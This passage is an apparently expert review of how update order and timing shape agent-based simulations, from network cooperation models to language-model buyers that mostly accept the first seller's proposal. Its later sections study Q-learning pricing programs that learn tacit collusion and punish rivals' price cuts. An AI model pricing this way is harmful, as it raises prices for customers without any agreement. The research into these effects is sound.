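Suppose a firm closes after three shortages in a row. Under the fixed order, two firms close after three periods. If the order is shuffled each period, a given firm has only a 0.8% chance of being short in all of the first three. With the closure rule, the order therefore affects how many firms survive, not just which ones go short.

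Independent draws add another source of inequality, because the same firm can act repeatedly before others get a turn. If each turn lets a firm buy one unit, the eight units go to 5.7 firms on average, and the rest get nothing. Over a long run, differences in the number of turns shrink relative to the average but don't disappear. In Axtell's example of 100 traders and 1,000 random pairings, the average trader takes part in 20 trades with a standard deviation of 4.4, so one trader commonly has 24 trades and another 16.

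First-mover advantage can also be removed without shuffling. In a second schedule that Wolf and colleagues tried, each firm bought its supplies and produced its goods before the next firm began. This favoured no firm even when the order was fixed, because every firm found some suppliers that had just restocked and others that had sold most of their goods. But shortages also became less common, since firms late in the list could use goods made earlier in the same period, so the schedule changed the economy's total output as well as its distribution.

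The size of a landscape's cells can affect how much agents compete. Sengupta, Bonnell and Chapman (2016), in *Interaction between scale and scheduling choices in simulations of spatial agents*, simulated a group of foragers and varied both cell size and the order in which the foragers acted. Order affected the results more strongly at some cell sizes than at others, so the result of a test of update order at one cell size may not hold at another. The effect also depended on how unevenly food was distributed. Sengupta and colleagues suggest considering whether foragers interact directly or only through the food they leave behind.

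Order can matter without scarcity if later agents see what earlier ones decided. In *Position* (2026), four language-model agents assessed the same applications in every possible order. With one small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 97.8%.

### Which process runs first

A program must also put processes in order when they happen at the same time in real life. Dumont, Barthelemy and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the Right Ordering of the Sequence of Models for the Evolution*, studied a simulation of the population of an area in the south-east of Sydney. Each simulated year consisted of ageing, deaths, births, marriages and divorces. They tested all 60 orders in which ageing comes before births, since putting births first would create two sets of newborns in the first year. They ran each order for ten simulated years with 20 random seeds.

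The runs fell into two clearly separate groups, depending only on whether ageing came before or after deaths. If agents aged first, they faced the death risk of people a year older, so the final population was smaller and younger. Moving births, marriages or divorces to a different place in the order made no significant difference.

The effect on total population was small. In 95% of runs, the final population was between 212,151 and 214,509, within about 0.6% of the average. Someone planning housing could probably ignore this, but someone estimating the number of elderly residents has more reason to check the order, because that number differed clearly between the two groups. Dumont and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each agent its own birthday and, if it was due to die that year, a date of death.

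### When an agent's state determines how often it acts

Shuffling and independent draws give every agent the same number of turns in the long run. Some schedules instead give more turns to agents in a particular state, such as those with more money or more extreme opinions. In *Agent Activation in a Replication of the Zero-Intelligence Trader Double Auction Market*, Comer, Loerch and Axtell compared both kinds of schedule in an influential market model.

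Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder built the model to find out whether markets work well because traders are clever or because the rules prevent bad trades. Six buyers and six sellers make random offers, but none may make one that would lose money. Comer and colleagues ran four versions of this market with different supply and demand. Besides uniform and random activation, they tried one schedule that favoured traders whose wealth was far from the average and another that favoured traders close to it. They ran every combination of market and schedule 2,000 times for 5,000 turns, where a turn is as many offers as there are traders.

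Gode and Sunder's main conclusion held, with traders earning between 97.9% and 99.96% of the maximum possible profit in every market under every schedule. With so many runs, even tiny differences were statistically significant. In the second market, profit averaged 1,017.2 under uniform activation and 1,016.6 under random activation, a difference of 0.06% of the 1,020 maximum.

The time the markets took to finish trading was another matter. The table gives the average turn of the last trade.

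| Schedule | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,377 | 504 | 415 | 270 |
| Uniform | 1,273 | 438 | 358 | 234 |
| Favours traders far from average wealth | 1,919 | 1,719 | 947 | 1,300 |
| Favours traders close to average wealth | 2,125 | 1,928 | 2,241 | 1,695 |

In the fourth market, the last trade came more than seven times later under the last schedule than under uniform activation. The figures for the two schedules based on wealth are too low, because some of their runs were still trading at turn 5,000. The delay probably occurs because the last profitable trade sometimes needs a trader that the schedule rarely picks. The choice of schedule therefore has little effect on how efficient the market eventually becomes, but a large effect on how long it takes to get there.

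Comer (2014), in *Who Goes First?*, replicated three published models from different fields and found similarly mixed results. Some differences between schedules were significant only statistically, while others substantially changed the outcome or the model's behaviour.

*Scheduler Dependencies in Agent-Based Models* (Mudigonda, Núñez-Corrales and colleagues, 2022) describes a contagion model in which an agent's position in a social network determined its priority in the update order. Agents could catch a disease, recover or die, and based their decisions partly on their surroundings and partly on what most of their contacts did. *Recovery of resonant stochastic fluctuations in an interacting-particle system-based contagion model* (Núñez-Corrales, 2022) compared this schedule with a fully random one. Prioritizing agents according to how central they were in the network introduced resonant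 fluctuations, random ups and downs that the system amplifies at certain rhythms. The character of these fluctuations depended on how strongly agents imitated one another. This effect comes from the update order and is separate from the errors that long time steps cause in epidemic models. The findings are preliminary and concern the pattern of the fluctuations, so they don't establish how much a forecast of infections or deaths would change.

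State-dependent activation can also have the opposite effect to the one a modeller would expect. In a 2008 opinion model by Sylvie Huet and colleagues, each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1 on each of two issues. When two agents meet, their opinions move closer if they roughly agree on both issues. If they agree on one but differ strongly on the other, they move further apart on the issue they agree on. If they are far apart on both, they ignore each other.

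With 1,000 agents, uniform and random activation lead to almost the same number of extremists, meaning agents with at least one opinion beyond 0.9 in either direction. Of four schedules, the one that gives extra turns to agents with extreme opinions produces the fewest extremists in five of nine parameter settings, and the one that gives extra turns to moderates produces the most in six. This is possibly because active extremists have more of the encounters that draw agents together, while active moderates have more of those that push them apart. In one of the nine settings the pattern reverses, with the most extremists when extreme agents get the extra turns and the fewest when moderates do.

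## What happens when some agents act faster than others?

Cooperation spreads more easily in a network when the best-connected players revise their strategies less often than the rest, and less easily when they revise more often. In a simulated market, AI buyers mostly bought from whichever seller answered first. The agents differ in how often they act in the first case and in how quickly they respond in the second.

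An agent's revision rate is how often it reconsiders its strategy. Its response time, or latency, is how long it takes to respond to an event. The age of its information is the time since the world was in the state the agent is reacting to. These can vary separately. For example, a shop may reprice once a week, answer customers' enquiries within a second and set its prices from month-old sales figures.

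Most tests of update schemes give every agent the same speed in all three senses. Huberman and Glance, for example, varied how old the scores were for the whole grid rather than for only some players. Exceptions include the schedules that gave extra turns to traders with a certain wealth or to agents with extreme opinions.

### Players with their own revision rates

In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) gave each player on a network its own revision rate in an otherwise standard model of death–birth updating. As before, b and c are the benefit and cost of helping a neighbour, but each player's payoff is now an average over its neighbours. Each player i has a Poisson clock with rate λ_i, so player i is the next to revise with probability λ_i divided by the sum of all the rates. The revising player then copies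 a neighbour.

Each run starts with one cooperator in a random position among defectors and ends when all N players have the same strategy. If payoffs made no difference, the cooperator would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/N, and the critical ratio C* is the value of b/c above which this happens.

Meng and colleagues compared three settings on networks of about 100 players with six neighbours each on average. When everyone revised at the same rate, scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links, had the highest C* and lattices had the lowest. When each player's rate was 1/k, where k is its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and the C* of scale-free networks fell below six, the threshold expected for a network where everyone has six neighbours. When the rate was k, so that hubs revised most often, scale-free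 networks did even worse than with equal rates, with a higher C*.

They also derived an exact formula for C* under weak selection:

```
D_n = sum over i and j of  k_i × p_ij(n) × η_ij
C*  = D_2 / (D_3 − D_1)
```

Here p_ij(n) is the probability that a random walk of n steps from player i ends at player j. The meeting time η_ij is the average time two random walkers starting at i and j take to meet, if each moves at the revision rate of the player it is visiting. The walks trace copying backwards. If they meet quickly, the two players probably got their strategies from the same source recently, so they are likely to have the same strategy. D_n therefore measures how much players n steps apart tend to differ in strategy.

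A cooperator and its rivals compete to be copied by the same neighbour, so they are two steps apart. The cooperator gets help from its neighbours, one step away, while a rival gets help from players who may be three steps away from the cooperator. C* is low if a player resembles its neighbours much more than players three steps away. The revision rates affect C* only through the meeting times.

### Two hubs and their leaves

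Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a double star, a network of two linked hubs, each with its own leaves. A leaf's only neighbour is its hub, so it copies the hub whenever it revises. To take over, cooperation usually has to spread to one hub, then to that hub's leaves, then to the other hub and finally to the remaining leaves. If a hub copies a defector too early, this progress can be lost.

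The table applies their formula to a double star with nine leaves per hub, or 20 players in total. In the middle column, the process starts just after a hub has become a cooperator.

| Hub's revision rate | Chance that all nine leaves revise before the hub does | C* |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of a leaf's (rate 1/k) | 76% | 1.31 |
| Same as a leaf's | 10% | 2.69 |
| Ten times a leaf's (rate k) | About 0.001% | 7.71 |

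If a cooperator's help is worth twice what the cooperator gives up to provide it, selection favours cooperation when hubs revise their strategies less often than leaves, but not when everyone revises equally often. A slow hub usually keeps its strategy long enough for all its leaves to adopt it. When a slow cooperating hub does revise, nine of its ten neighbours are cooperators, so it will probably copy one of them. A slow defecting hub also spreads its strategy to its leaves, but that lowers its own payoff because it no longer has cooperators to exploit.

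This changes the calculation behind the death–birth threshold, which relied on a cooperator having on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival. Meng and colleagues found that this difference is greater than one when hubs are slow and less than one when they are fast. When the difference is larger, cooperation can spread even if each act of help brings a smaller benefit.

Differences in speed alone hardly changed C* on lattices and other networks where everyone has about the same number of neighbours, whether revision rates followed a uniform, normal, exponential or power-law distribution. On large uneven networks, C* falls below the average number of neighbours if the better-connected player in each linked pair revises less often, and rises above it if that player revises more often. The journal version, *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*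 (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024), extends the result to snowdrift games and stag hunts and presents an algorithm that searches for the rates with the lowest C*. The algorithm slowed the hubs down on uneven networks, and even on a lattice, equal rates did not give quite the lowest C*.

However, "favoured" is a weak standard. With 100 players, it means that a lone cooperator has more than a 1% chance of taking over, and Meng and colleagues needed ten million runs per setting to measure such small differences. They note that the first cooperator would not survive under strong selection. The theory also assumes that players copy successful neighbours, but Meng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people on uneven networks did not cooperate more. The participants responded to how much their neighbours cooperated rather than to their payoffs.

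### Other ways to be slow

A player can also change its strategy rarely because it is reluctant to copy others. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Wang (2026) has all players update at the same rate but gives each its own weight θ on its present strategy. Under weak selection, a player that updates keeps its strategy with a probability of about θ and otherwise copies one of the neighbours it has consulted. A player with θ = 0.9 therefore copies a neighbour about a tenth as often as one with θ = 0.

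On regular networks, the distribution of θ made no difference. On scale-free networks, cooperation spread more easily when hubs had the highest θ and less easily when they had the lowest. This agrees with the result for slow hubs, except that when the average θ was low, cooperation did slightly better if the hubs had lower θ. This difference may arise because a slow clock only postpones a player's decision, while θ also lets the player's own payoff count when it decides whether to switch. A defector next to a cooperator has a high payoff, which helps it resist switching.

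Wang also varied how many neighbours each player consulted. On uneven networks, cooperation did best when hubs consulted more neighbours than poorly connected players did.

Differences in speed can matter on a regular grid too if they affect how successful each player appears. In *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (Wu, Rong and Holme, 2009), 10,000 players on a grid each had a probability p of revising their strategy in each round. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate p. There was more cooperation when half the players had p = 0.1 and half had p = 0.9 than when everyone had p = 0.5, which gives the same average rate, or p = 0.18, which gives the same average time between revisions.

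But a slow player in this model also has longer to build up its fitness, the score that others compare before copying. Fitness resets to 1 after each revision and then moves towards the player's current payoff, closing a tenth of the gap each round in the mixed population. A player who earns 3 every round has a fitness of 1.2 after one round and 2.3 after ten. Fast players tend to have lower fitness, so they copy the slow ones. At b = 1.1, about 76% of the slow players and 66% of the fast ones eventually cooperated. Wu and colleagues also used much stronger selection than Meng and colleagues, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that revision rates hardly matter on a lattice.

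Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008), in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, varied how readily others copied a player, not how often the player revised its strategy. On a scale-free network, cooperators survived up to a temptation to defect of b = 1.09 when all players were equally easy to copy, and up to b = 1.26 when about half were harder to copy. When every player was equally hard to copy, the run took longer but ended in the same state as when none were, because slowing everyone by the same factor changes only the timescale. A test that slows all players equally therefore can't detect the effect of differences between them.

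*An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (2025) reports more cooperators when the gaps between revisions followed an exponential or power-law distribution than when they were fixed. However, all players revised together when the gaps were fixed, so switching to random gaps both varied the gaps and removed synchrony. Either change could have raised cooperation.

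### Buyers that take the first offer

Response time matters most when an agent can close a deal before other offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It can search for businesses, message them, check for replies and pay. A business's agent can answer questions and send an order proposal with items and prices. The main experiments had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

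Bansal and colleagues tested separately whether buyers favoured businesses that came first in the search results and whether they favoured those whose proposals arrived first. Position in the search results made little difference to the leading commercial models. Arrival order made a large difference to every model that completed purchases. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the project, gives these shares:

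| Buyer's model | Bought from first proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14B, completed no purchases. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference that Bansal and colleagues report. When it hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

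The reported advantage for response speed over quality is 10- to 30-fold. The preference for early proposals is clear, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought from the first proposal 14 times and from the third once, and one additional purchase from the third would have halved the ratio from 14 to 7. Buyers with no preference would choose the first of three proposals at least 14 times out of 15 in only about two of every million such experiments. They would choose it at least nine times, GPT-4.1's total, in about 3% of experiments.

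The words "over quality" also overstate what the published test shows. In the search-position test, the three businesses differed only in their place in the list. For proposals, Bansal and colleagues report only the shares by order of arrival, not how much worse or more expensive the first offer could be before a buyer would turn it down. The figures therefore show how much an early reply helps when offers are similar, but not how much quality a buyer gives up for speed.

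In another experiment in the same market, customers' welfare (the value of what they received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads buyers to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first, and that it confuses some models. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. When buyers instead received the three best matches, welfare came close to the maximum with several models. This is indirect evidence that taking an early offer may do buyers little harm when all the sellers are suitable.

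These models are now more than a year old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the arrival test with the leading models of late 2026. Newer studies cover related effects. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, a model must pass a check for the first-proposal effect before a researcher can infer what it prefers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a strong bias among AI shoppers towards options presented early. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced later opening offers from both buyers and sellers. These findings make it plausible that newer models still favour early offers, but choosing from a complete list is a different task from deciding whether to wait for another offer.

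### Why equal response times hide the effect

Suppose three sellers make equally good offers to buyers who choose as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If seller A always answers first, it makes about 93% of the sales. If the simulator gives all three the same response time and breaks ties at random, each seller comes first a third of the time and makes a third of the sales. Buyers who ignored arrival order would also give each seller a third of the sales, so a researcher could not detect the bias from market shares alone.

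Researchers could still detect a preference for early offers by logging which proposal came first in each sale, but they could not detect a failure to wait if the simulator delivers all the proposals together. Bansal and colleagues think that buyers accept the first acceptable offer without comparing alternatives. A buyer with that habit might still compare offers well when three arrive at once, because there is nothing left to wait for.

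Differences in response time could reverse a conclusion about competition. Suppose seller A answers in two seconds and charges $12, while seller B answers in ten seconds and charges $10 for the same meal. If the simulation gives both sellers the same response time, the buyer sees both offers and chooses B, so the sellers compete on price. With the real response times, the buyer may pay A before B's offer arrives. B would then gain more from a faster model than from a lower price, but this incentive can't appear in a simulation where both sellers respond at the same speed.

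Many schedules cannot represent such differences. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market for AI agents, divides time into steps of two simulated hours and gives agents a probability of being selected to act in each step. That probability controls how often an agent acts, but the model cannot represent an eight-second difference between two sellers' response times. A real platform could deliberately remove the difference by holding proposals and releasing them together, as a batch auction does. A simulation with equal response times would suit that platform, but not a platform that delivers each proposal as soon as it is ready.

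### When the world does not wait

Most simulations pause while a language model produces its answer, so the model always acts on current information. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that keeps running. Four agents have to spread out over four rooms, one of which is deadly, and only one agent knows which one it is. They have 35 seconds to talk before voting opens. A model that takes three seconds per turn can finish 11 turns in that time, while one that takes nine seconds can finish three.

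The slower model's messages also arrive later and may refer to a situation that has passed. Casey and colleagues therefore classified the informed agent's honesty twice, once from everything it wrote and once from what the other agents received, in the order they received it. The two classifications differed in only 13 of 392 games, but the game also accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline so that slow models would not count as absent.

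An agent that thinks slowly takes fewer turns, sends its messages later and acts on older information. Swapping a fast model for a slow one changes all three at once, so researchers can't tell from that swap alone which of them changed the result. The two models may also differ in ability.

An agent that outperforms another when the simulation waits for it to think may not do so when events continue in the meantime. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), agents worked in a simulated environment where hazards kept developing while they thought. Each agent's score was the share of the available value it secured. Once thinking took up simulated time, GPT-3.5's score fell by 0.12 on average, while that of the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 0.41. Simple rule-based agents, which decide almost instantly, were largely unaffected.

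*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on multiplayer shooting games, compares turn-based with real-time play. All the models scored lower on average in real time, with the largest drop in the cooperative level, where agents must coordinate with teammates as the game continues. In competitive play, delays also weakened the stronger opponents, so the gap between models sometimes narrowed. A turn-based test could therefore overstate the advantage a strong but slow agent would have over weaker ones in real time.

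## Does simulated collusion between pricing algorithms depend on timing?

In simulations, the effect of timing on collusion depends largely on what the pricing algorithms can observe. Algorithms that can observe a rival's current price learn to keep prices high whether the firms reprice together, in turn or at random moments. Algorithms that observe only the rival's average price, or nothing at all, learn to do so only if the firms often reprice at the same moment.

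Tacit collusion is when firms keep prices high without any agreement. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so firms whose software learned to collude tacitly by itself might not be breaking the law. Researchers have simulated this kind of collusion under several kinds of timing, which makes it a useful test case.

### How a pricing algorithm learns

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation, or state. A pricing program keeps a table with a row for each state, such as the prices both firms charged last time, and a column for each price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that state.

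1. The program looks up the current state and usually charges the price with the highest value. Sometimes it explores by charging a random price.
2. It collects its profit and observes the new state.
3. It revises the entry it has just used, then starts again.

```
new value = (1 − r) × old value + r × (profit + δ × best value in new state)
```

The learning rate r sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profits count. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which charging a high price means cooperating and undercutting the rival means defecting.

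### Repricing at the same moment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that set prices simultaneously. Each firm's algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered what both firms had charged in the previous period, so it had 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. The algorithms began with random prices and explored less over time.

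Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

```
profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)
              / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)
```

Competitive profit is what the firms earn in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is the most they could earn by acting as one firm. The profit gain averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. At the settings examined most closely, it was 85%, equivalent in this market to profits about 44% above the competitive level. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

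To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too. For example, when both had settled at 1.78, with costs of 1, the other program dropped to about 1.54. In most cases, both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more than it gained. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which distinguishes collusion from prices that merely happen to be high.

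### Repricing in turn

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulated two Q-learning programs that took turns setting prices. Each price lasted two periods, and each program was given only its rival's current price. The products were identical, so the cheaper firm got all the customers.

With seven possible prices, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above a competitive benchmark and neither firm could have gained by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of these runs, the firms shared the full monopoly profit.

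When the number of possible prices was increased to 25, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The firms typically undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. The same firm made the jump every time, and the other profited from it. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark.

Klein thinks competing programs are unlikely to reprice at exactly the same moment, as they do in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change prices very quickly, and that holding a price for two periods, as Klein's programs do, may itself make coordination easier. Comparing their results can't show how timing affects collusion, because the two simulations also differ in their products, the prices the programs can choose from and what the programs remember.

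### A different meaning of "synchronous"

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) uses "synchronous" and "asynchronous" to describe how a program revises its table of values for each price. Under asynchronous learning, a program revises only the value of the price it has just charged. Under synchronous learning, it also calculates what every other price would have earned and revises all the values. The firms set prices at the same moment in both cases.

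The pricing algorithms had no memory and were set up to maximize only current profit, so they couldn't punish a price cut. Costs were 2, and customers would pay up to 10. Under asynchronous learning, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. Under synchronous learning, every run ended at 2.13, which is a competitive price.

The high prices come from a mistake that the programs never correct. If both firms charge 8.34, they split the market and earn 3.17 each. A firm that undercut its rival by one step, to 8.24, would earn 6.24. But its program gave 8.24 a low value earlier, when the rival was charging less, and it can't revise that value without charging 8.24 again.

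Synchronous learning requires information about the rival's price and how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues therefore also tried programs that used only the fact that raising a price never increases sales. The median price was again 2.13, and the highest was 3.84.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, then gave the programs a memory of the last prices and made them take future profits into account. The median price was 10, the monopoly level, under asynchronous learning and 6.25 under synchronous learning. The highest competitive price in this version was about 2.5, so synchronous learning lowered prices, but no longer to a competitive level.

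When researchers vary the timing itself, synchronous updating is worse for customers. The results above could suggest that it protects them, but those results don't test timing.

### Giving each firm its own clock

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) gives each firm a Poisson clock. When a firm's clock rings, that firm reprices, and its rival reprices at the same moment with probability q. The firms always reprice together at q = 1 and independently at q = 0. At q = 0.5, two-thirds of each firm's updates coincide with an update by its rival.

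They first tested programs with no information about the rival and no memory. When these programs rarely explored, prices stayed high if q was high but were close to competitive if q was low.

A small example shows why. Two firms each use a pricing program that can charge a high or a low price. Each firm earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 4 and the other earns 0. Both programs estimate the value of the high price as 2 and the low price as 2.5, so both charge the low price. They update these estimates using only current profit, with a learning rate of 0.1.

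As the programs keep earning 1, the value of the low price falls to 1.98 after four updates. The value of the high price is still 2 because neither program has used it. If they reprice together, both switch to the high price and earn 3, which favors staying there.

If the programs reprice separately, the first to switch to the high price earns 0. Its value for the high price drops to 1.8, so it returns to the low price at its next update. The other program has earned 4 from its low price and has less reason to switch. Mutual defectors faced the same obstacle in Wardil and da Silva's model, where a pair could start cooperating only if both switched in the same step.

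The example also depends on the value assigned to the high price staying the same while no program charges that price. High prices among programs without memory therefore require both asynchronous learning, in Asker and colleagues' sense, and synchronous timing.

Conjeaud and colleagues then tested two versions of programs with memory. When a program received its rival's current price, profits remained very high even at q = 0. When it received only the rival's average price since its own last update, profits were high only at high q. At low q, profits were barely above what random pricing would earn, and these programs showed hardly any sign of punishing price cuts.

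The difference is probably due more to the information each firm has about its rival's price than to simultaneous moves. If both firms always reprice together, the rival's price is constant between updates, so the average equals the price the rival actually charged. If they reprice independently, the rival reprices between two of a firm's updates half the time. A rival that charges 1.90 for the first four fifths of that interval and 1.50 for the last fifth has an average price of 1.82. From that average, the program can't distinguish a sharp recent cut from a small earlier one, which makes it hard to punish either.

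The table combines the results of these studies with those of Calvano and colleagues and Klein.

| What a program sees of its rival | Profits if firms reprice together | In turn | On independent clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest price | High | High, often with price cycles if there are many prices | High |
| Average price since its own last update | High | Not tested | Little better than random pricing |
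| Nothing | High if it rarely explores | Not tested | Close to competitive |

The first row is the best supported, since three groups found high profits with different timing. The other two rows rely mainly on Conjeaud and colleagues, who used only ten runs per setting for the programs with memory. Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains for programs without memory even though the firms repriced at the same time, possibly because the programs in their study explored much more.

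These differences matter for regulation. Klein suggests that making firms reprice at the same time would prevent collusion in the turn-taking market, provided the programs also can't react to past prices. Conjeaud and colleagues instead suggest randomly varying when programs update. Klein's remedy would prevent punishments, but programs without memory might still reach high prices together. Random timing would stop that, though it would do little to stop collusion between programs that see each other's current prices.

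Conjeaud and colleagues also point to petrol stations. Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001, and most of the research they cite links the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices public without fixing when stations could change them, and competition increased. Both outcomes fit their simulations, but the two markets also differ in ways other than timing.

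### Does learned collusion survive a change after training?

If two pricing programs stop learning after settling on constant prices, they are in a rest state, so changing the timing won't change their prices. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 64% of runs ended at constant prices. The rest ended in price cycles, which changing the timing could alter.

A more demanding test would force a price cut under the new timing and check whether the old prices return. The programs would pass through different price combinations on the way back, including some they had rarely visited in training. None of these studies runs that test on programs with memory.

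Conjeaud and colleagues changed the timing for programs without memory. Two programs, each choosing between a high and a low price, first updated synchronously 100,000 times and alternated between periods of high and low prices. They then switched to updating on independent clocks. In the run that Conjeaud and colleagues present, the programs no longer returned to high prices together and charged the low price most of the time. They were still learning, so the run did not test a fixed strategy.

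There is more evidence on changing the rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs kept learning and settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original 85%. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the re-pairing with learning switched off, and coordination falls by 80%. Programs evidently learn to coordinate with one particular rival, so their strategies might also depend on the timing they were trained with.

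Results from the same audit cast doubt on whether punishment keeps prices high. In 914 of 1,024 pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, and a forced price increase set off the same retaliation as a cut. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the figure Calvano and colleagues reported. But the best deviation against a rival with a fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average, so punishment would not have deterred a firm that searched for that deviation.

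Calvano and colleagues had also calculated best replies, and found an average loss of only about 0.2% from not playing them. The two studies' figures might be so far apart because they used different settings or measured the gain differently. But both studies found high prices, so that result is better established than the explanation for it.

### How long is a period?

Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle at mid-range settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such figures with the pace of German petrol price changes, which is about one an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, argues that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to matter to a firm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 review, adds that there is little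 evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But in their own test with new partners, most of the coordination didn't carry over, which weakens the second argument. A stronger reply is that better algorithms may need less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that some algorithms more advanced than Q-learning learned collusive pricing much faster in a subset of runs.

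Shortening the period also moves the discount factor δ closer to 1, because a profit one minute from now is worth almost as much as a profit now. In Klein's simulations, a moderate increase in δ raised profits, but learning broke down when δ was very close to 1. Changing the length of a period therefore changes what the programs can learn, unless other settings change with it.

### When one firm reprices more often

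Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that unequal repricing speeds can raise prices without punishment or agreement. They collected hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs from five large online retailers. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, they explain that some of these retailers repriced weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster retailers reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less than those rivals.

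In Brown and MacKay's model, a difference in speed can make both firms' prices higher than if they set them simultaneously. The slow firm knows that its rival will react to whatever price it sets, so it has less to fear from charging more. The fast retailers' low prices are therefore not necessarily a sign of strong competition.

For example, suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells 168 units minus twice its own price in dollars plus its rival's price. Each firm's most profitable price is then $42 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If both firms set prices at the same time, the equilibrium price is $56. If one firm can reprice as soon as the other has set its price, the faster firm charges $1 more for every extra $4 the slower firm charges.

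| Timing | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | $56 | $56 | $6,272 | $6,272 |
| Fast firm reacts | $60 | $57 | $6,300 | $6,498 |

Both prices rise and both firms earn more, although each maximises only its own profit. The fast firm charges less than the slow one, as in the retail data, and gains more. It gains by reacting to its rival's price, whereas the fast sellers in Magentic Marketplace gained by reaching the buyer first.

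The retail data support the model's assumptions about speed and its prediction about which firm charges less. They don't directly show what prices would have been if all five retailers had repriced equally often, so the claim that unequal speed raises prices depends more on the model than on the data. Klein notes that the model assumes complete information, which real firms may not have.

This effect can't appear in a simulation where the firms always reprice together. Calvano, Klein, Asker, Conjeaud and their colleagues all gave competing firms the same average repricing speed, so their simulations don't show whether a fast learner and a slow one would keep prices higher than two equally fast learners would.

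## What have timing tests shown in simulations of language-model agents?

Scheduling strongly affects how many messages language-model agents send and who is in contact with whom. There is much less evidence on whether it changes what the agents agree on or how much they cooperate, because researchers have rarely run the same simulation under two schedules and compared the outcomes.

In these simulations, a language model replaces the local rule. The program sends the model a prompt describing an agent's character and situation, and the model's reply becomes the agent's next action. The program still has to determine when to send each prompt and which recent events to include.

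### How the simulators schedule agents

Many simulators run in synchronous rounds, basing every agent's prompt on the previous round and applying all the replies together. Others make agents take turns, so each prompt can include what earlier agents have done. Some give every agent a fixed chance of acting in each round, as in partial synchrony, and some prompt each agent for the time of its next action.

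Simultaneous rounds save time because the program can send all the prompts in parallel. If each reply takes two seconds, 625 agents need about 21 minutes to act one after another, but only two seconds if the server can handle all the prompts at once. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) concede in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that software built for simultaneous actions can be faster for this reason, but they argue against it on other grounds.

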